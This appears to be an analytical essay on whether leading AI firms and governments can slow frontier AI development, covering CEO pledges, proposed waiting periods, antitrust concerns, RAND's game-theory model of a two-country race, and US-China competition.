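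Amodei published his first essay on the subject on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

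The firms could agree quickly because so few of them were leading the race, but agreeing that everyone should slow down committed them to very little. OpenAI says it still makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It now publishes a measure of how well its models predict text so that others can follow its progress, but Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes comparison hard.

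A private agreement might also be illegal, because competitors that jointly decide to produce less can break cartel laws. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The models of collusion described earlier are therefore a closer match than they first appear. Government rules would avoid this legal problem.

Governments have mostly responded with encouragement. President Trump was sceptical of slowing down, but on 29 September leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Hassabis endorsed the call.

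In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. He suggested requiring firms to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large firms could afford its fixed costs and start-ups could not. A compliance bill of $50 million would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year, but half of a start-up's $100 million budget. Rules meant to relieve competitive pressure could therefore reduce the number of competitors. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to firms at or near the front, though he leaves it to regulators to define that threshold. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, sees no need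 to slow down.

### RAND's model of two states

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the harm from the extra danger.

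Against a slow rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but if it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. A danger that reduces each country's payoff by 10 then leads to a race, while one that reduces it by 40 makes restraint possible.

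In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, and they profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each earns 5 a round if both go slowly and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. Suppose also that c is 10 and that any breach leads both to accelerate permanently. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 to each country and breaking it is worth about 82. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 66.5. An agreement that is stable while AGI looks distant can therefore collapse as AGI gets close.

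Abraham and colleagues consider only two countries, but their first version is easy to extend. Suppose accelerating makes a country four times as likely to win as each slower rival, as in the two-country example. The gain from being the only one to accelerate is then 24 with two countries, about 27 with three, 24 again with five and 17 with ten. Changing the value of coming second matters more. If latecomers could copy most of the technology, raising B from 20 to 60, the gain with two countries would fall from 24 to 12.

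The model assumes that both governments see the same risks, that AGI is certain to arrive, and that the danger is equally large whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second careless programme added to the danger, a country would have some reason to stay slow even after its rival had sped up.

### Are the United States and China racing?

Arbel and Tokson would say that RAND's A and B are closer together than politicians believe. They argue that a country could turn a military lead in AI into a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its rival, which is not what people mean by winning a race. Knowledge also spreads to rivals. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

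The main reply is that AI may soon improve itself, which would make a small lead grow instead of shrink. Arbel and Tokson answer that research usually brings diminishing returns, and that the need for chips and electricity would hold the leader back until others caught up. The reply deserves more weight than they give it, because in Sytsma's simulations, described earlier, a lead often kept growing when AI sped up its own improvement. Nobody yet knows whether AI will speed up its own improvement enough for this to happen.

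Even if the prize does not exist, the race may be real, because American officials plainly expect to lose something if China finishes first. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave an almost pure example of competitive pressure on safety when he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI does not do what people intend.

The evidence about China is more mixed. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China's leaders may care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most advanced models. The smuggled chips and the data centre at Horinger would serve either purpose. If China's leaders are mainly pursuing adoption, American officials are hurrying to beat a rival with a different goal.

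Those who think the race is real disagree about how much time America's lead allows. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks American companies can slow down enough to make the risks very small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research at once and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

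If Congress imposed a 90-day wait and firms produced a new frontier model twice a year, American firms would lose about six months of progress a year, assuming each day of waiting delayed progress by a day. At that rate, a 12-month lead over China would last two years, and a six-month lead would last one. The actual loss would be smaller, because firms could do other work while they waited. Even so, Lifland's objection holds if safety takes anything like a decade.

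### Two states or a dozen firms?

The leading American firms are each other's closest rivals. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting over business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Abraham and colleagues themselves mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. The American firms would probably compete hard even if China had no AI industry.

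RAND's model assumes that governments direct their countries' developers. This poorly describes the United States in 2026, when companies paused without a government order and then asked the federal government for rules. Counting all of the 22 or more firms that train large models would also be a mistake, since most are too far behind to affect what the leaders do in the near term.

Once a government considers a law, the number of states matters more than the number of developers. A single American law could bind every firm that has ever held first place, and it would end much of the pressure these firms put on one another. Competition with China would then be the main limit on how much they could slow down, and only two governments would need to agree on any further measures.
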